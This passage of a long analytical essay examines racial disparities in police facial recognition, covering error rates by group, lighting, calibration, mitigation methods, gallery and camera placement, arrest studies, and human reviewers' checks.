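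With ArcFace, a widely used open method, Black women had 49 false matches per 10,000 comparisons when both pictures were under-exposed, and 33 when both had medium brightness. White men had about 1 per 10,000 at medium brightness. Better exposure therefore helped, but Black women's rate was still 34 times that of white men, and Black men's rate was about four times that of white men. The medium brightness range was wide, so Black faces within it may still have been darker on average.

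A commercial program gave a very different result on the same photographs. At medium brightness, it produced 65 percent fewer false matches for Black men than for white men, and about half as many for Black women as for white women. This shows that the usual racial gap is not inevitable, but Wu and colleagues could not explain the result because the company's methods and training data were secret.

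Bad lighting can also put white people at a disadvantage. In *Lights, Camera, Matching*, which also concerns missed matches, Pangelinan, Bezold and colleagues (2025) found that white women scored lower than Black women when compared with their own mugshots. Over-exposure had washed out part of the face in many of the white women's pictures. Selecting pictures with more evenly distributed brightness narrowed the difference by up to 57.6 percent. *GANDiff FR* (2025), which tested synthetic faces and varied one factor at a time, also identifies lighting as the most notable source of group differences.

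Skin tone is a weaker explanation. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations* describes two experiments in which Krishnapriya, Bowyer, King and colleagues looked only at Black men. If darker skin caused false matches, the pairs of strangers with the highest similarity scores should have included more of the darkest faces. The researchers compared pairs scoring just above the level that only 1 in 10,000 pairs of strangers reaches with pairs from the middle of the range. Three people graded the skin tone of each face on a six-step scale, and the grades hardly differed between the two samples. A second experiment, with colour-corrected photographs, six graders and an automatic measure, gave the same result.

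The experiments are good evidence against a simple rule that darker skin means more false matches, but they compared dark skin with darker skin, because almost none of the men had skin in the two lightest grades. Some earlier work on web photographs found that accuracy generally fell as skin became darker, although *Analysis of Manual and Automated Skin Tone Assignments for Face Recognition Applications* (2021) notes that the darkest grade did not have the lowest accuracy.

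### Shared features, hair and face shape

A more promising explanation for false matches is that the software uses features that people of the same race or sex tend to share. If these features count towards similarity, they raise the score for two different Black women without helping to tell them apart. Howard and Sirotin (2020), in *Quantifying the Extent to Which Race and Gender Features Determine Identity*, found that commercial programs use some of these features, although most of the features they use are unrelated to race or gender. Howard and Sirotin think a program could avoid the race-linked features with somewhat lower accuracy, but say commercial programs don't currently do this.

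Researchers have tested hairstyle and face shape mainly as explanations for the gap between men and women. Albiero and colleagues found that the face filled 25 to 45 percent of the image in most women's mugshots and 45 to 70 percent in most men's, partly because women's hair covered more of their faces. When they compared pictures with equal areas of visible face, Black and white women no longer had more missed matches than men, but they still had more false matches. Equalising the proportions of men's and women's faces made no visible difference.

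The review reports no separate test of makeup, and none of these experiments shows that hair or face shape explains the racial gap. But they are relevant to the error rates for Black women, who often have the highest false match rates. Albiero and colleagues found that the software rated pairs of different women as more alike than pairs of different men, and this difference was largest among Black people in their data.

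### Image quality

Krishnapriya and colleagues checked the mugshots they studied against the international standard for passport photographs. Of the pictures of Black people, 48 percent passed, compared with 57 percent of the pictures of white people. Excluding the rest mainly reduced missed matches, and the difference in pass rates did not account for the difference in scores between the races.

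Poor image quality can greatly increase errors in one-to-many searches. Bhatta and colleagues shrank probe images to 28 by 28 pixels and searched for people who were in the gallery. In more than 10 percent of searches for women, the program ranked a stranger first. Poor quality hardly changed strangers' scores but lowered the true match's score, sometimes below a stranger's. In these conditions, error rates differed much more between women and men than between Black and white people.

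*Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* reports the opposite pattern, with false positives most common near normal image quality and missed matches increasing with blur and low resolution. The results may conflict because the tests counted matches differently. Bhatta and colleagues always took the top-ranked face, whereas a program with a threshold may return nothing for a bad picture. Poor image quality is therefore a well-supported cause of errors in general but a less certain cause of the racial gap.

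### A forensic test with synthetic faces

The Netherlands Forensic Institute produced the most detailed recent test of surveillance-style images. Almost no collections of real security footage have known identities and enough people from each group, so Geradts (2026), in *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison*, used image generators to create 4,991 synthetic people from 18 ancestry groups, balanced by sex and age. Geradts made passport photographs of them, placed them in everyday scenes, and degraded the results to resemble CCTV stills and video. Eight programs, including a commercial one that forensic laboratories use, compared 689,484 pairs of pictures. When a pair showed two different people, both had the same ancestry and gender.

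The groups hardly differed on passport photographs. On video, the commercial system was tested at a threshold that gave 1 false match in 1,000 comparisons overall. Its false match rate was 2.5 times the average for Indonesian faces and 2.0 times the average for Afro-Caribbean faces, though the uncertainty is large (ranges of 1.4 to 3.7 and 1.1 to 3.1). European faces had almost no false matches. At this threshold, the system also missed 44 percent of true matches on video.

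Geradts then looked at how courts might use the scores. A forensic examiner can convert a score into a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the score would be if the pictures showed the same person than if they showed different people. This conversion, called calibration, relies on pairs of pictures that the examiner already knows show the same person or different people. If the examiner uses one calibration for everyone, a score that is quite common between Afro-Caribbean strangers will look as incriminating for them as it does for Europeans, even though it is rarer between European strangers.

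On CCTV stills, a single calibration overstated the evidence for Afro-Caribbean faces and understated it for European faces. The most overstated and most understated groups differed by a factor of more than seven. For the most affected groups, across CCTV and video, the ratio was about twice as high as it should have been. A court could not detect this from the system's average performance.

The synthetic faces exaggerated some of these differences. One generator made West African faces so alike that Geradts had to discard 70 percent of them as near-duplicates, compared with 26 percent of Northern European ones. With a second generator, the group differences in the likelihood ratios were about half as large. Geradts therefore ran checks on three collections of real photographs. The table gives false match rates relative to the typical rate in each collection.

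| Real photographs | Programs | Indian | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | The commercial system | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Balanced Faces in the Wild (BFW) | Average of six open programs | 1.70 | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| RFW | Average of six open programs | 1.14 | 1.63 | 0.13 |

The real photographs confirm a large gap between Black and white faces, with error rates about 3 to 13 times as high for Black faces. They do not clearly confirm the result for Afro-Caribbean faces, because Black faces were above the average in only one of the three collections. Using a single calibration for all groups also favoured white people. It overstated the evidence for Black faces, relative to white faces, about 3.5 times on BFW and 1.6 times on RFW.

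Geradts also tested whether bad pictures could explain the differences. Allowing for image quality, sex, age and features such as glasses reduced the effect of ancestry on strangers' scores only from 0.42 to 0.35 standard deviations. The remaining effect is a little smaller than the shift in the example of groups A and B.

### What repairs achieve

Training on balanced data narrows the gap between groups on some tests but not on others. Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning*, trained the same network on a balanced and an unbalanced set. They measured inequality in false match rates on a scale from 0, where all groups have the same rate, to 1. On the BFW test, inequality was 0.44 with balanced training and 0.82 without it. On the RFW test, it was 0.64 either way, and the network found 74 percent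 of true matches with balanced training and 79 percent without it. The unbalanced set was larger, which may explain its advantage on RFW.

Linghu and colleagues made more progress by changing the training method. They trained the network to distinguish the most similar faces of different people within each group, since these pairs are the most likely to be falsely matched. With a larger network and balanced data, this cut inequality on BFW from 0.64 to 0.34 and found slightly more true matches. Inequality on RFW fell only from 0.64 to 0.58 with a standard-sized network.

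Developers can also generate a balanced training set. *SynthFaces* (2026) describes a network trained on synthetic people that was the fairest in its comparison. It averaged 76 percent accuracy on five standard tests, while Linghu and colleagues' ordinary baseline network averaged about 96 percent on the same tests. The paper attributes the lower accuracy to an earlier stage of training. The result is of little use to the police until accuracy improves.

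Setting a separate threshold for each group can directly equalise false match rates. When Krishnapriya and colleagues set each race's threshold to give 1 false match in 10,000 comparisons, two of the four programs missed more true matches for Black people than for white people, and the other two missed fewer. The police would also have to judge an unknown person's race from a poor picture, and if they guessed wrong, they would apply the wrong threshold. Geradts rejects separate calibrations for similar reasons, and found that they did not improve the likelihood ratios overall.

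Score normalisation does not use racial labels. The program compares the probe image with several hundred unrelated faces, then judges each score by how unusual it is for that probe. A face that resembles many others needs a higher score to stand out. In Geradts's synthetic video test, one version of this method cut the ratio between the highest and lowest group false match rates from 33 to 12, and reduced missed matches from 53 to 30 percent. On real faces degraded to CCTV quality, the ratio fell from between 3.2 and 3.9 to about 2.

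However, the same version was unsafe on another collection of real surveillance pictures, where 4 to 7 percent of pairs of different people received a likelihood ratio that favored a match. It also would not help with a fixed-length candidate list, because it rescales all of a probe's scores in the same way and so does not change the ranking of the gallery faces.

Better cameras and lighting reduce both false matches and missed matches. But in Wu and colleagues' data, fewer than 4 percent of the comparisons between Black women involved two under-exposed pictures, so correcting those would hardly lower the overall false match rate for Black women. New equipment also does not improve old mugshots, and police rarely control the camera that recorded the suspect.

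Raising the threshold is the simplest way to protect people from false matches. As in the invented example, it reduces false matches for every group even when the ratio between groups grows. But it also makes the system miss more true matches, and this can affect groups unequally. At its strictest setting, the old British police software missed far more true matches for Black men than for Asian men. Poor footage makes the choice harder, because a stricter threshold would add to the misses of a system that already misses 44 percent of true matches.

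### How far design is responsible

Nkonde and Benjamin are right that design affects who bears the errors. Differences in lighting and image quality do not explain most of the gap in false matches, and the commercial program that reversed the gap on the same mugshots shows how much can depend on the product. Developers decide whether to use features linked to race, and someone has to decide whether one threshold should apply to everyone. Developers also choose their tests, and *SynthFaces* reports that white faces make up about 63 to 88 percent of the pairs in five standard benchmarks. A company that set its threshold on such a test would be basing it mainly on comparisons between different white people.

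The evidence is weaker for the common claim that the problem comes from having too few Black faces in the training data and that adding more would solve it. The pattern is also broader than anti-Blackness. In Geradts's tests, Indian and Southeast Asian faces often had more false matches than Black faces, while white faces had exceptionally few.

None of these experiments shows that a developer meant to disadvantage anyone. But NIST has published error rates by demographic group since 2019, so a company that sells police a product with a large gap can no longer plausibly say it could not have known.

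## Whose faces are stored and whose streets are watched

Even if police software made false matches at the same rate for every group, it could still return innocent Black residents as matches more often, because the results also depend on whose faces are in the gallery, whom police search for and where they put the cameras. Benjamin's claim that galleries and cameras perpetuate past patterns of policing therefore needs evidence other than error rates.

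### Mugshots, driving licences and the web

In February 2016 Chris Wilson, a Black student at the University of South Florida, helped block the entrance to the state fair to protest its treatment of Black students. Police arrested Wilson for trespass and took a mugshot. Wilson paid a fine and did community service, and prosecutors dropped the charge. According to *The Perpetual Line-Up* (Garvie, Bedoya and Frankle, 2016), the photograph probably went into two facial recognition databases that more than 200 agencies search. It would stay there for life unless Wilson went to court to have it removed.

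*The Perpetual Line-Up*, published by Georgetown Law, is the study of police databases that Benjamin relies on. The researchers sent public records requests to more than 100 agencies and got substantive replies from 90. At least 52 of these had used or acquired facial recognition. About 117 million American adults, or roughly half, were in a photo database that police could search. Most were there because they had a driver's licence, since at least 26 states let police search licence photographs or request a search.

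The report's evidence on race is less direct. Garvie and colleagues inferred from arrest figures that mugshot galleries were likely to contain a disproportionate number of Black faces, but they did not count the faces in any gallery. In Minnesota in 2014, Black people were 5.4 percent of the population and 24.5 percent of those arrested, while white people were 82.1 percent and 57 percent. That is about 6.5 times as many arrests per Black resident as per white resident. The gap in a gallery could be smaller or larger, because one person may be arrested several times and a gallery builds up over many years. But a gallery made from those arrests would very likely be heavily skewed.

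A mugshot gallery can contain a disproportionate number of Black faces even if police are no more likely to arrest Black offenders than white ones. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) compared arrests with offences for violent crimes. Within a state, Black and white offenders were about equally likely to be arrested for murder and rape. For robbery and assault, white offenders were generally more likely to be arrested, largely because arrest rates were lower in places where more of the offenders were Black. For serious violence, the excess of Black mugshots probably reflects differences in offending more than biased arrests. This conclusion does not extend to minor offences, because police have much more choice about whether to look for them.

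Keeping mugshots of people who were never convicted is harder to defend. Garvie and colleagues report that Michigan requires biometric data to be destroyed when a person is found innocent or the charges are dropped, and they recommend that other states do the same. The Daily Herald reported in 2016 that police databases were rarely "scrubbed" in this way.

Galleries of licence photographs reflect the adult population more closely and have continued to grow. New America's *Civil Rights Concerns Regarding Law Enforcement Use of Face Recognition Technology* later reported that at least 31 states gave police access to licence photographs and that potentially more than 133 million Americans were in searchable databases.

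The largest galleries are built from images on the web. Clearview AI, which sells searches to police, said in 2023 that it had collected 30 billion images, Capital B reported. The largest galleries now hold more than twice as many, though one person may appear in hundreds of images. People can be included without an arrest record, but those who post more photographs, or whose friends do, are easier to find.

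Which photographs police search can affect who gets caught. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, federal investigators identified well over 1,000 people, most of them white. Capital B reports that investigators used facial recognition to match pictures of the attack with photographs on social media and, in some cases, driver's licences. A search of mugshots alone would have missed anyone who had never been arrested.

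### How the gallery and the error rate combine

Most false matches are between people of the same group, so the earlier formula is more informative if *N* counts only the gallery faces in the probe's group and *f* is the false match rate between strangers in that group. If *f* is 1 in 10 million and the gallery has a million such faces, the chance of at least one false match is about 10 percent. With three million faces, it is about 26 percent. If *f* is also three times as high, it is about 59 percent. Together, the two threefold increases raise the average number of false matches per search ninefold, from 0.1 to 0.9.

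This is the risk that one search goes wrong, which differs from an innocent resident's risk of being wrongly returned. A hypothetical state with 500,000 Black and 4.5 million white adults can illustrate the difference. Its mugshot gallery includes 30 percent of the Black adults and 8 percent of the white adults, while its licence gallery includes all adults. The software's *f* is 1 in 10 million for both groups, and police run 1,000 searches for suspects from each.

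| | Mugshots: Black adults | Mugshots: white adults | Licences: Black adults | Licences: white adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces in the gallery | 150,000 | 360,000 | 500,000 | 4.5 million |
| Chance of a false match in one search | 1.5% | 3.5% | 4.9% | 36% |
| False matches per 100,000 adults after 1,000 searches | 3 | 0.8 | 10 | 10 |

When police search mugshots, a search for a white suspect is more likely to return the wrong person, yet a Black adult is almost four times as likely as a white adult to be wrongly matched, even with equal error rates. Searching the licence gallery instead removes that gap by exposing everyone to more false matches, and it leaves Black adults with over three times the risk they faced with mugshots.

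The licence gallery usually includes the real offender, who may rank above the innocent stranger in the results, an advantage the table leaves out. When police search mugshots for someone who has never been arrested, every face the software returns belongs to the wrong person.

Garvie and colleagues recommend that police search mugshots by default, with innocent people removed, and usually need a court order to search driver's licence photos. They acknowledge that there are "no easy answers", since mugshots are more racially skewed than licence photos. On these invented numbers, their choice is still better for innocent Black residents, although it doesn't end the unequal treatment.

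### Counting cameras in New York

Amnesty International tried to measure where New Yorkers are exposed to facial recognition by counting cameras. Between April and June 2021, thousands of volunteers mapped more than 25,500 cameras they could see in Google Maps street images, according to El-Bawab and Alfonseca (2022), in *More facial recognition technology reported in non-white areas of NYC*. Amnesty and a group of data scientists then compared the map with census data and records of stop-and-frisk, the practice of stopping and patting down people officers consider suspicious.

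Areas with more non-white residents had more cameras, and areas with many cameras also had more police stops. East New York in Brooklyn had the most cameras, with 577 at its intersections. Its population is 54 percent Black and 30 percent Hispanic, NY City Lens reported.

The map shows cameras whose pictures police could use for facial recognition, not cameras that were running it. John Miller, then a deputy police commissioner, told ABC News that the department's facial recognition tools "are not attached to those cameras". Robert Boyce, a retired chief of detectives, said that camera footage was often too poor to search and that detectives more often relied on pictures from social media. If Boyce is right, a map of cameras is a fairly poor guide to whom police search for.

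Comparing camera locations with police stops also can't show why the cameras are there. The map would look much the same whether police put cameras and officers where there is more violence or where they expect trouble from Black residents. The comparison is good evidence that Black and Hispanic New Yorkers are watched more, but it provides little evidence about the reason or about facial recognition in particular.

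The pharmacy chain Rite Aid is a clearer case. It chose to use facial recognition mainly in disproportionately non-white communities, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. The software itself was running there, so the choice of location directly determined whose faces it scanned.

### Whom police search for

The race of the people in probe images is better evidence than camera locations, but few American forces publish it. In 2016 Garvie and colleagues knew of only one agency that regularly told the public even how often it searched. Only nine of the 52 agencies said they audited searches for misuse. The sheriff of Pinellas County, Florida, whose system ran about 8,000 searches a month, said, "We don't police our users."

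After New Orleans allowed facial recognition again in 2022, 93 percent of police requests to use it were for Black suspects, although 58 percent of residents were Black, according to PushBlack's *How Is This City's Facial Recognition Technology Reinforcing Anti-Blackness?*. Per resident, police requested searches for Black suspects almost ten times as often as for everyone else. The 93 percent figure appears to come from the police department's first-year data. Thompson (2024) reports in *One Year of New Orleans Police Department Facial Recognition Data* that Politico analysed that data.

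That is a very large gap, but it is hard to interpret without the total number of requests, because 13 out of 14 would also come to 93 percent. The right baseline is also the suspects in the crimes police were investigating, not the city's residents. If victims described nearly all of those suspects as Black, the searches would reflect the descriptions; otherwise, detectives were choosing to use the software more readily against Black suspects.

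Officers have the most discretion when they carry the software with them. By 2014, two years after mobile facial recognition was introduced in San Diego County, more than 800 officers from 28 agencies had it, and there was still no policy on its use. Garvie and colleagues describe a civil rights lawyer who for several months received about one complaint a day from people whom officers had photographed without asking or explaining why. The complaints almost stopped once the county made its policy public in 2015.

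Big Brother Watch (2026), a civil liberties group that opposes the technology, reported in November that London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) is trying handheld facial recognition with 100 officers. US immigration agents have used a phone app called Mobile Fortify to identify people in the field since 2025. A handheld search starts with a person the officer has already picked out, so any racial pattern in who gets stopped also appears in who gets scanned.

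### Live cameras in London

Police choose where to use live facial recognition and whom to put on the watchlist. The Met scanned more than three million faces between September 2024 and September 2025 and made 962 arrests as a result. Of the people arrested, 549 were wanted by the courts and 347 by the Met, according to Biometric Update's *Metropolitan Police to expand live facial recognition use even amid legal challenge*. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports that more than a quarter of the arrests involved suspected violence against women and girls, including rape and strangulation.

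These are substantial benefits, and many of the victims must have been Black Londoners. The dispute is over who bears the burden of the scanning. Zoë Garbett, a Green member of the London Assembly who wants the Met to stop using the technology, found that over half of the 2024 deployments were in areas with a larger share of Black residents than London as a whole. The London Assembly's *New report by Zoë Garbett AM urges immediate pause* (2026) names Thornton Heath (40 percent Black), Northumberland Park (36 percent) and Deptford High Street (34 percent).

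"Over half" is less striking than it sounds, because quite a lot of London has an above-average Black population. The named places are better evidence because their Black populations are far above average. But an area's residents are not necessarily the people who walk past a camera on its high street.

Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged by the Met's system that year were Black, the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reported. Officers did not stop four of the ten and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. The Met replied that the sample was very small and that any imbalance was "not statistically significant".

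The Met's reply is plausible only if one would expect around half or more of the ten to be Black when the software errs equally for everyone. If the expected share were 40 percent, eight or more would be Black in about one such year in 80. At 50 percent, this would happen in about one year in 18, and at 60 percent, in about one in six.

It could have been that high. A false alert occurs when the software matches a passer-by to a similar face on the watchlist, so the expected share depends on the racial mix of both the crowd and the watchlist. If Black people were 40 percent of the crowd and an even larger part of the watchlist, they could account for more than half of the false alerts even if the software were unbiased. Anyone defending the software this way would be admitting that Black people were overrepresented both in the crowds the cameras scanned and on the watchlist. The Met could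 settle the matter by publishing the ethnic make-up of its watchlists and an estimate for the crowds.

Two trials show how much the choice of place and watchlist can matter. In Croydon, south London, over 470,000 people passed cameras on lampposts and other street fixtures during a six-month pilot, and the Met made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). Liang (2026) reports in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that London's rail police scanned more than 500,000 faces at a cost of £320,000, with one false match and no arrests directly from the technology.

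Croydon's results support the Met's view that it uses facial recognition where it can find wanted people. They don't show that Croydon has more offenders than other places, because the arrests also depend on whom police put on the watchlist. The Met now plans fixed cameras in the West End and Soho, which draw so many visitors that the people scanned there should be less representative of any one borough.

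A member of the public asked the Metropolitan Police, in a freedom of information request, why it had used live facial recognition at the Notting Hill Carnival, a celebration of Caribbean culture, in August 2025 but not at the Unite the Kingdom rally three weeks later. One pair of events can't establish a pattern, since the two differ in many other ways, but the comparison would be easier to judge if police published their reasons for each deployment.

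Some people who distrust the technology would still accept limited use of it. Jorgensen and colleagues describe a British workshop of 30 police officers, community representatives and academics. All three groups that returned a rating for live facial recognition called it a medium risk, meaning that police should use it only in specific contexts and with rigorous checks. The organisers recruited people who already worked on racial bias or AI in policing, so the result may not reflect public opinion.

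### Arrests in cities that use facial recognition

If unequal galleries and deployments affect policing, their effects should appear in arrest data. In *Facial recognition systems in policing and racial disparities in arrests*, Johnson, Johnson and colleagues (2022) looked for such effects in 1,136 American cities in 2016, combining a federal survey of police agencies with FBI arrest figures and census data.

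Police forces that buy facial recognition may serve bigger or poorer cities, so a plain comparison between cities with and without the technology would have been misleading. The researchers instead used a doubly robust method, which combines two models. The first estimates how likely each city was to adopt the technology, given its measured characteristics, and weights the cities to make the two groups comparable. The second predicts arrest rates from the same characteristics. The combined estimate is sound if either model is right, as long as no important difference between the cities has gone unmeasured.

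Facial recognition was associated with a larger racial gap in arrests. Black arrest rates were higher than the models predicted they would be without the technology, and white arrest rates were lower. The pattern was stronger for adults than for young people.

Johnson and colleagues write that the technology "contributes to" the disparity, but one year of data cannot establish that. A city that was already getting tougher on crime might, for that reason, both buy facial recognition and arrest more Black people. Later events make this explanation plausible. Dave (2022) reports in *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises* that New Orleans and Virginia moved to lift their bans as crime rose, and that homicide reports in New Orleans had gone up 67 percent in two years.

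The fall in white arrests is also hard to explain as an effect of the software. A search tool could lead to more arrests of Black people, but it has no obvious way of preventing arrests of white people, unless it diverts officers' time. A difference between the cities themselves would explain both the rise in Black arrests and the fall in white arrests.

The small number of matches is another reason for doubt. The New York Police Department got 2,510 potential matches from facial recognition in 2019, by PushBlack's figures, or about 3 for every 10,000 residents. American police made roughly 300 arrests per 10,000 residents in 2016. Some agencies used the software much more than New York did, but a typical city would have needed a great many searches to noticeably change its overall arrest rate.

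Two of the study's authors argue in Scientific American's *Police Facial Recognition Technology Can't Tell Black People Apart* that even error-free software would probably widen the gap, because police are already concentrated in many Black neighbourhoods and because officers may follow a computer's advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Both explanations are reasonable, but the city data do not measure either.

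*Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (2025) used a stronger design and reached a different result. Using data on 268 cities from 1997 to 2020, it compared the change in each city after it adopted facial recognition with the change over the same period in cities that had not, which removes any lasting difference between them. Homicide and other felony violence fell after adoption, most in the cities that adopted early, and racial disparities in arrests for violent offences did not grow.

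This method can still go wrong if cities bought facial recognition at the same time as they adopted other measures that reduce violence, and the point about scale applies to a fall in homicide too. The two studies don't flatly contradict each other, because the later result covers only violent offences. Any added disparity may be in arrests for lesser offences, where police have more discretion. Still, the later study is a good reason not to cite the 2022 result as proof that facial recognition causes unequal arrests.

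### Does deployment follow crime?

Police answer most of these findings by saying that they go where the crime is. Miller told ABC News that the victims of violent crime in New York were "overwhelmingly" people of colour, who demanded that police catch those responsible. *Racial Disparities in the Enforcement of Marijuana Violations in the US* (2022) describes an earlier study that made a similar argument about drugs, suggesting that deploying police to high-crime areas without regard to race led to more encounters with minorities, and so to unequal arrests.

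The best test, by Chen, Christensen and colleagues (2026), used anonymised phone location data to follow nearly 10,000 officers in 21 of America's largest cities. Police spent 0.36 percent more time in a neighbourhood for each additional percentage point of Black residents, or about 18 percent more where the Black share was 50 points higher. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for population density, income and other measures of social status, and crime-driven demand for policing.

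Crime therefore doesn't fully explain where American police go. The study tracked officers, so it can't show that the same is true of cameras or live facial recognition, but the people who decide where to send patrols often also decide where to put cameras. Chen and colleagues also found that police presence statistically accounted for 57 percent of the higher arrest rate in neighbourhoods with more Black residents. Each arrest can add a mugshot to the gallery, which makes the person more likely to be matched, correctly or not, in every later search.

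Black residents would not necessarily be better off with fewer police. Chalfin, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Police Force Size and Civilian Race*, estimate that each additional American officer prevents about 0.1 homicides, and that the benefit per head is twice as large for Black people as for white people. Larger forces also make more arrests for minor "quality-of-life" offences, disproportionately of Black people. The same deployment can therefore save Black lives and add many Black residents who have done nothing serious to the mugshot gallery. Excluding mugshots from minor arrests would reduce their number in the gallery without giving up the lives saved.

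Claims about high-crime areas also depend on how police measure crime. Jorgensen and colleagues note that the chance of an offence coming to police attention varies with race, sex and age. If a force chooses locations from its own arrest records, past patrols help to justify future ones. They add that analysts can find stable hotspots of violence by combining police figures with hospital and ambulance data, which depend less on where officers patrol. A force could compare its camera locations with those records to show that it puts cameras where crime occurs.

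## How a false match passes human checks

A wrong face on a candidate list does no harm until somebody acts on it, and police policies rely on people to catch the mistake first. Under St. Louis policy, for example, facial recognition results are "nonscientific" and "should not be used as the sole basis for any decision", according to The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025). A reviewer, a detective and often a witness each get a chance to reject the wrong person. But all of them start from a face the software picked because it resembles the offender, and sometimes police have altered the offender's picture before the search.

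### Edited and substituted photographs

In April 2017 a New York store camera recorded someone apparently stealing beer. The face was pixelated and partly hidden, and a facial recognition search returned no useful matches. A detective thought the suspect looked like the actor Woody Harrelson, so detectives searched with a clear photograph of Harrelson. They picked a candidate from the results, and police eventually arrested that person for petty larceny. The same unit used a picture of a New York Knicks player to look for a man wanted for assault.

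New York Police Department presentations also describe heavy editing of suspects' photographs. In one example, detectives searched Google for "Black Male Model" and pasted a model's lips over a suspect's open mouth. In others, they inserted open eyes, mirrored half a face, blended photographs of two different people, or used an editing tool to create a left cheek and a whole chin. The software treats the added features like real ones, so a high similarity score may partly reflect features that are not the suspect's. Lips chosen because the model was Black might also pull the search towards features that many Black men share, but this is a guess based on how the software works, and no measurement supports it yet.

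Some departments have also allowed searches with artists' sketches. In a 2013 test, a commercial program searched a gallery of 10,000 photographs and returned 200 candidates for each sketch. The right person was among them for only 4 to 7 percent of the sketches, compared with the 2 percent expected if the 200 had been chosen at random.

An altered probe image also weakens the next check. A reviewer who compares a candidate with a sketch can't discover that the sketch is wrong. Comparing the candidate with the original photograph helps, but if the photograph was too poor for the software to use, the reviewer may not be able to use it either.

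The New York department's tally for October 2011 to April 2017 lists 2,878 arrests and 5 misidentifications among 3,817 possible matches. It does not separate edited pictures from unedited ones, and it can include only the mistakes that police discovered. When Georgetown researchers made these practices public, the department did not dispute the facts but said it was reviewing its protocols, according to Campus Safety Magazine's *NYPD Tampered with Facial Recognition Results, Researchers Say*.

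### Choosing from a candidate list

The best-known test of reviewers is *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015). In it, White, Dunn and colleagues searched more than a million Australian passport photographs with an older version of the Cognitec software that British police use. For each probe image, participants saw eight similar faces and had to pick the right person or say that the person was absent. Half of the lists included the right person.

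Untrained participants, mostly students, were correct on 48 percent of the lists, and so were passport officers who checked such lists as part of their daily work. Specialist facial examiners, who had much more training, were correct on 69 percent. They picked the wrong face less often than the other groups, but were just as likely to miss a face that was there. In police work, avoiding wrong picks is the more valuable skill for innocent people, because a wrong pick puts them at risk.

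These percentages do not measure the error rate of police reviewers. The study had only seven examiners, everyone had just 18 seconds per list, and many of the photographs were taken years apart. On the other hand, passport pictures are far clearer than most security footage. Accuracy among the passport officers ranged from 20 to 85 percent and had no relation to years of service. This is probably the most useful result for a police force, because experience alone evidently does not make someone a good reviewer.

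Selecting people for ability may work better. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, seven "super-recognisers", people with exceptional natural ability, scored 76 percent on the same kind of list, which was not significantly different from the examiners' 69 percent. Many American users have been neither selected nor trained. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, cite a US government audit which found that only 5 percent of the FBI agents using facial recognition had completed formal training.

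Argueta and colleagues describe an experiment by Heyer and colleagues in which Australian government face examiners reviewed lists of 10, 50 or 100 candidates. The examiners picked more wrong faces and found fewer right ones when the lists were longer. The list in the Robert Williams case had 243 candidates.

Better software can make the reviewer's job harder too. Clothier and colleagues found that reviewers were less accurate with lists from newer algorithms than with lists from older ones, both at finding the right person and at recognising that the person was absent. This is probably because software that measures resemblance well fills the list with closer lookalikes, even when the offender is not in the gallery. The older software was not safer overall, however, since it was more likely to leave the right person off the list.

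### Faces of another race

People's difficulty with faces of other races, known as own-race bias, could affect reviewers and witnesses. *Effects of Changes in Background Colour on the Identification of Own- and Other-Race Faces* reports that witnesses in lineup experiments are much more likely to pick an innocent person of a different race. *The Effects of Handedness Consistency on the Identification of Own- and Cross-Race Faces* (2025) reports that more recent reviews find the bias "reliable, though small".

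According to the latter paper, the Innocence Project has implicated the bias in at least 40 percent of DNA exonerations where the conviction rested mainly on eyewitness testimony. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often witnesses in comparable cases identify someone of another race. A witness who misidentified someone of another race might also have made the same mistake with someone of their own.

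The evidence on reviewers is mixed. White and colleagues unexpectedly found slightly higher accuracy on non-white faces (52 percent) than on white ones (48 percent). They think this is probably because about three quarters of Australian passport holders are white, so the software could find closer lookalikes for white people. In a gallery with many Black faces, that effect would work against Black people, and a white reviewer's own-race bias could add to it. An all-white review team is therefore a reasonable worry, but these results do not show how much difference it makes.

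### A computer's answer and a criminal record

In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) tested how a suggested answer affects people comparing two faces. They analysed the responses of 343 volunteers, who rated pairs of photographs on a seven-point scale from "absolutely certain" that the people were different to "absolutely certain" that they were the same. Some volunteers saw each pair labelled "same person" or "different people". The researchers told one group that the labels came from a computer and another that they came from a human.

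The labels moved the ratings by about one step on the scale. They did not make volunteers worse at telling matching pairs from non-matching ones, which suggests that people were still looking at the faces. But the labels changed how much resemblance volunteers required before calling two faces a match, and a "same person" label reduced it, much like lowering the match threshold in the software.

The form of the computer's answer also affects people's judgements. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) compared showing participants a similarity score with showing them only a verdict. Accuracy was the same, but people who saw only the verdict leaned more towards answering "match" and were overconfident about difficult pairs.

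Stewart and Kukucka's experiment more closely resembled a police search. They showed 149 American adults a real surveillance camera image of an offender, along with three candidates, all presumably innocent. In one task, each candidate came with a randomly assigned confidence score of 98, 90 or 84. Participants thought the candidate with the highest score looked most like the offender, rating the resemblance 4.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.2 for the candidate with the lowest score. Yet they picked the three candidates almost equally often.

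In the other task, the researchers randomly described one candidate as having committed similar crimes, one as having been in prison at the time, and one as having served in the military. Participants picked the supposed repeat offender 51 percent of the time, about twice as often as either of the others. The made-up criminal record had a clearer effect on their choices than the made-up computer score.

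The faces in the criminal-record task were all Black and those in the score task were all white, while most participants were white. The experiment therefore can't show whether the record was more persuasive than the score or whether white participants were easier to sway when judging Black faces. The participants also weren't trained reviewers. Still, many systems show a candidate's criminal history beside the photograph. If past policing gave a Black candidate a longer record, that policing could influence the reviewer's choice as well as which faces are in the gallery.

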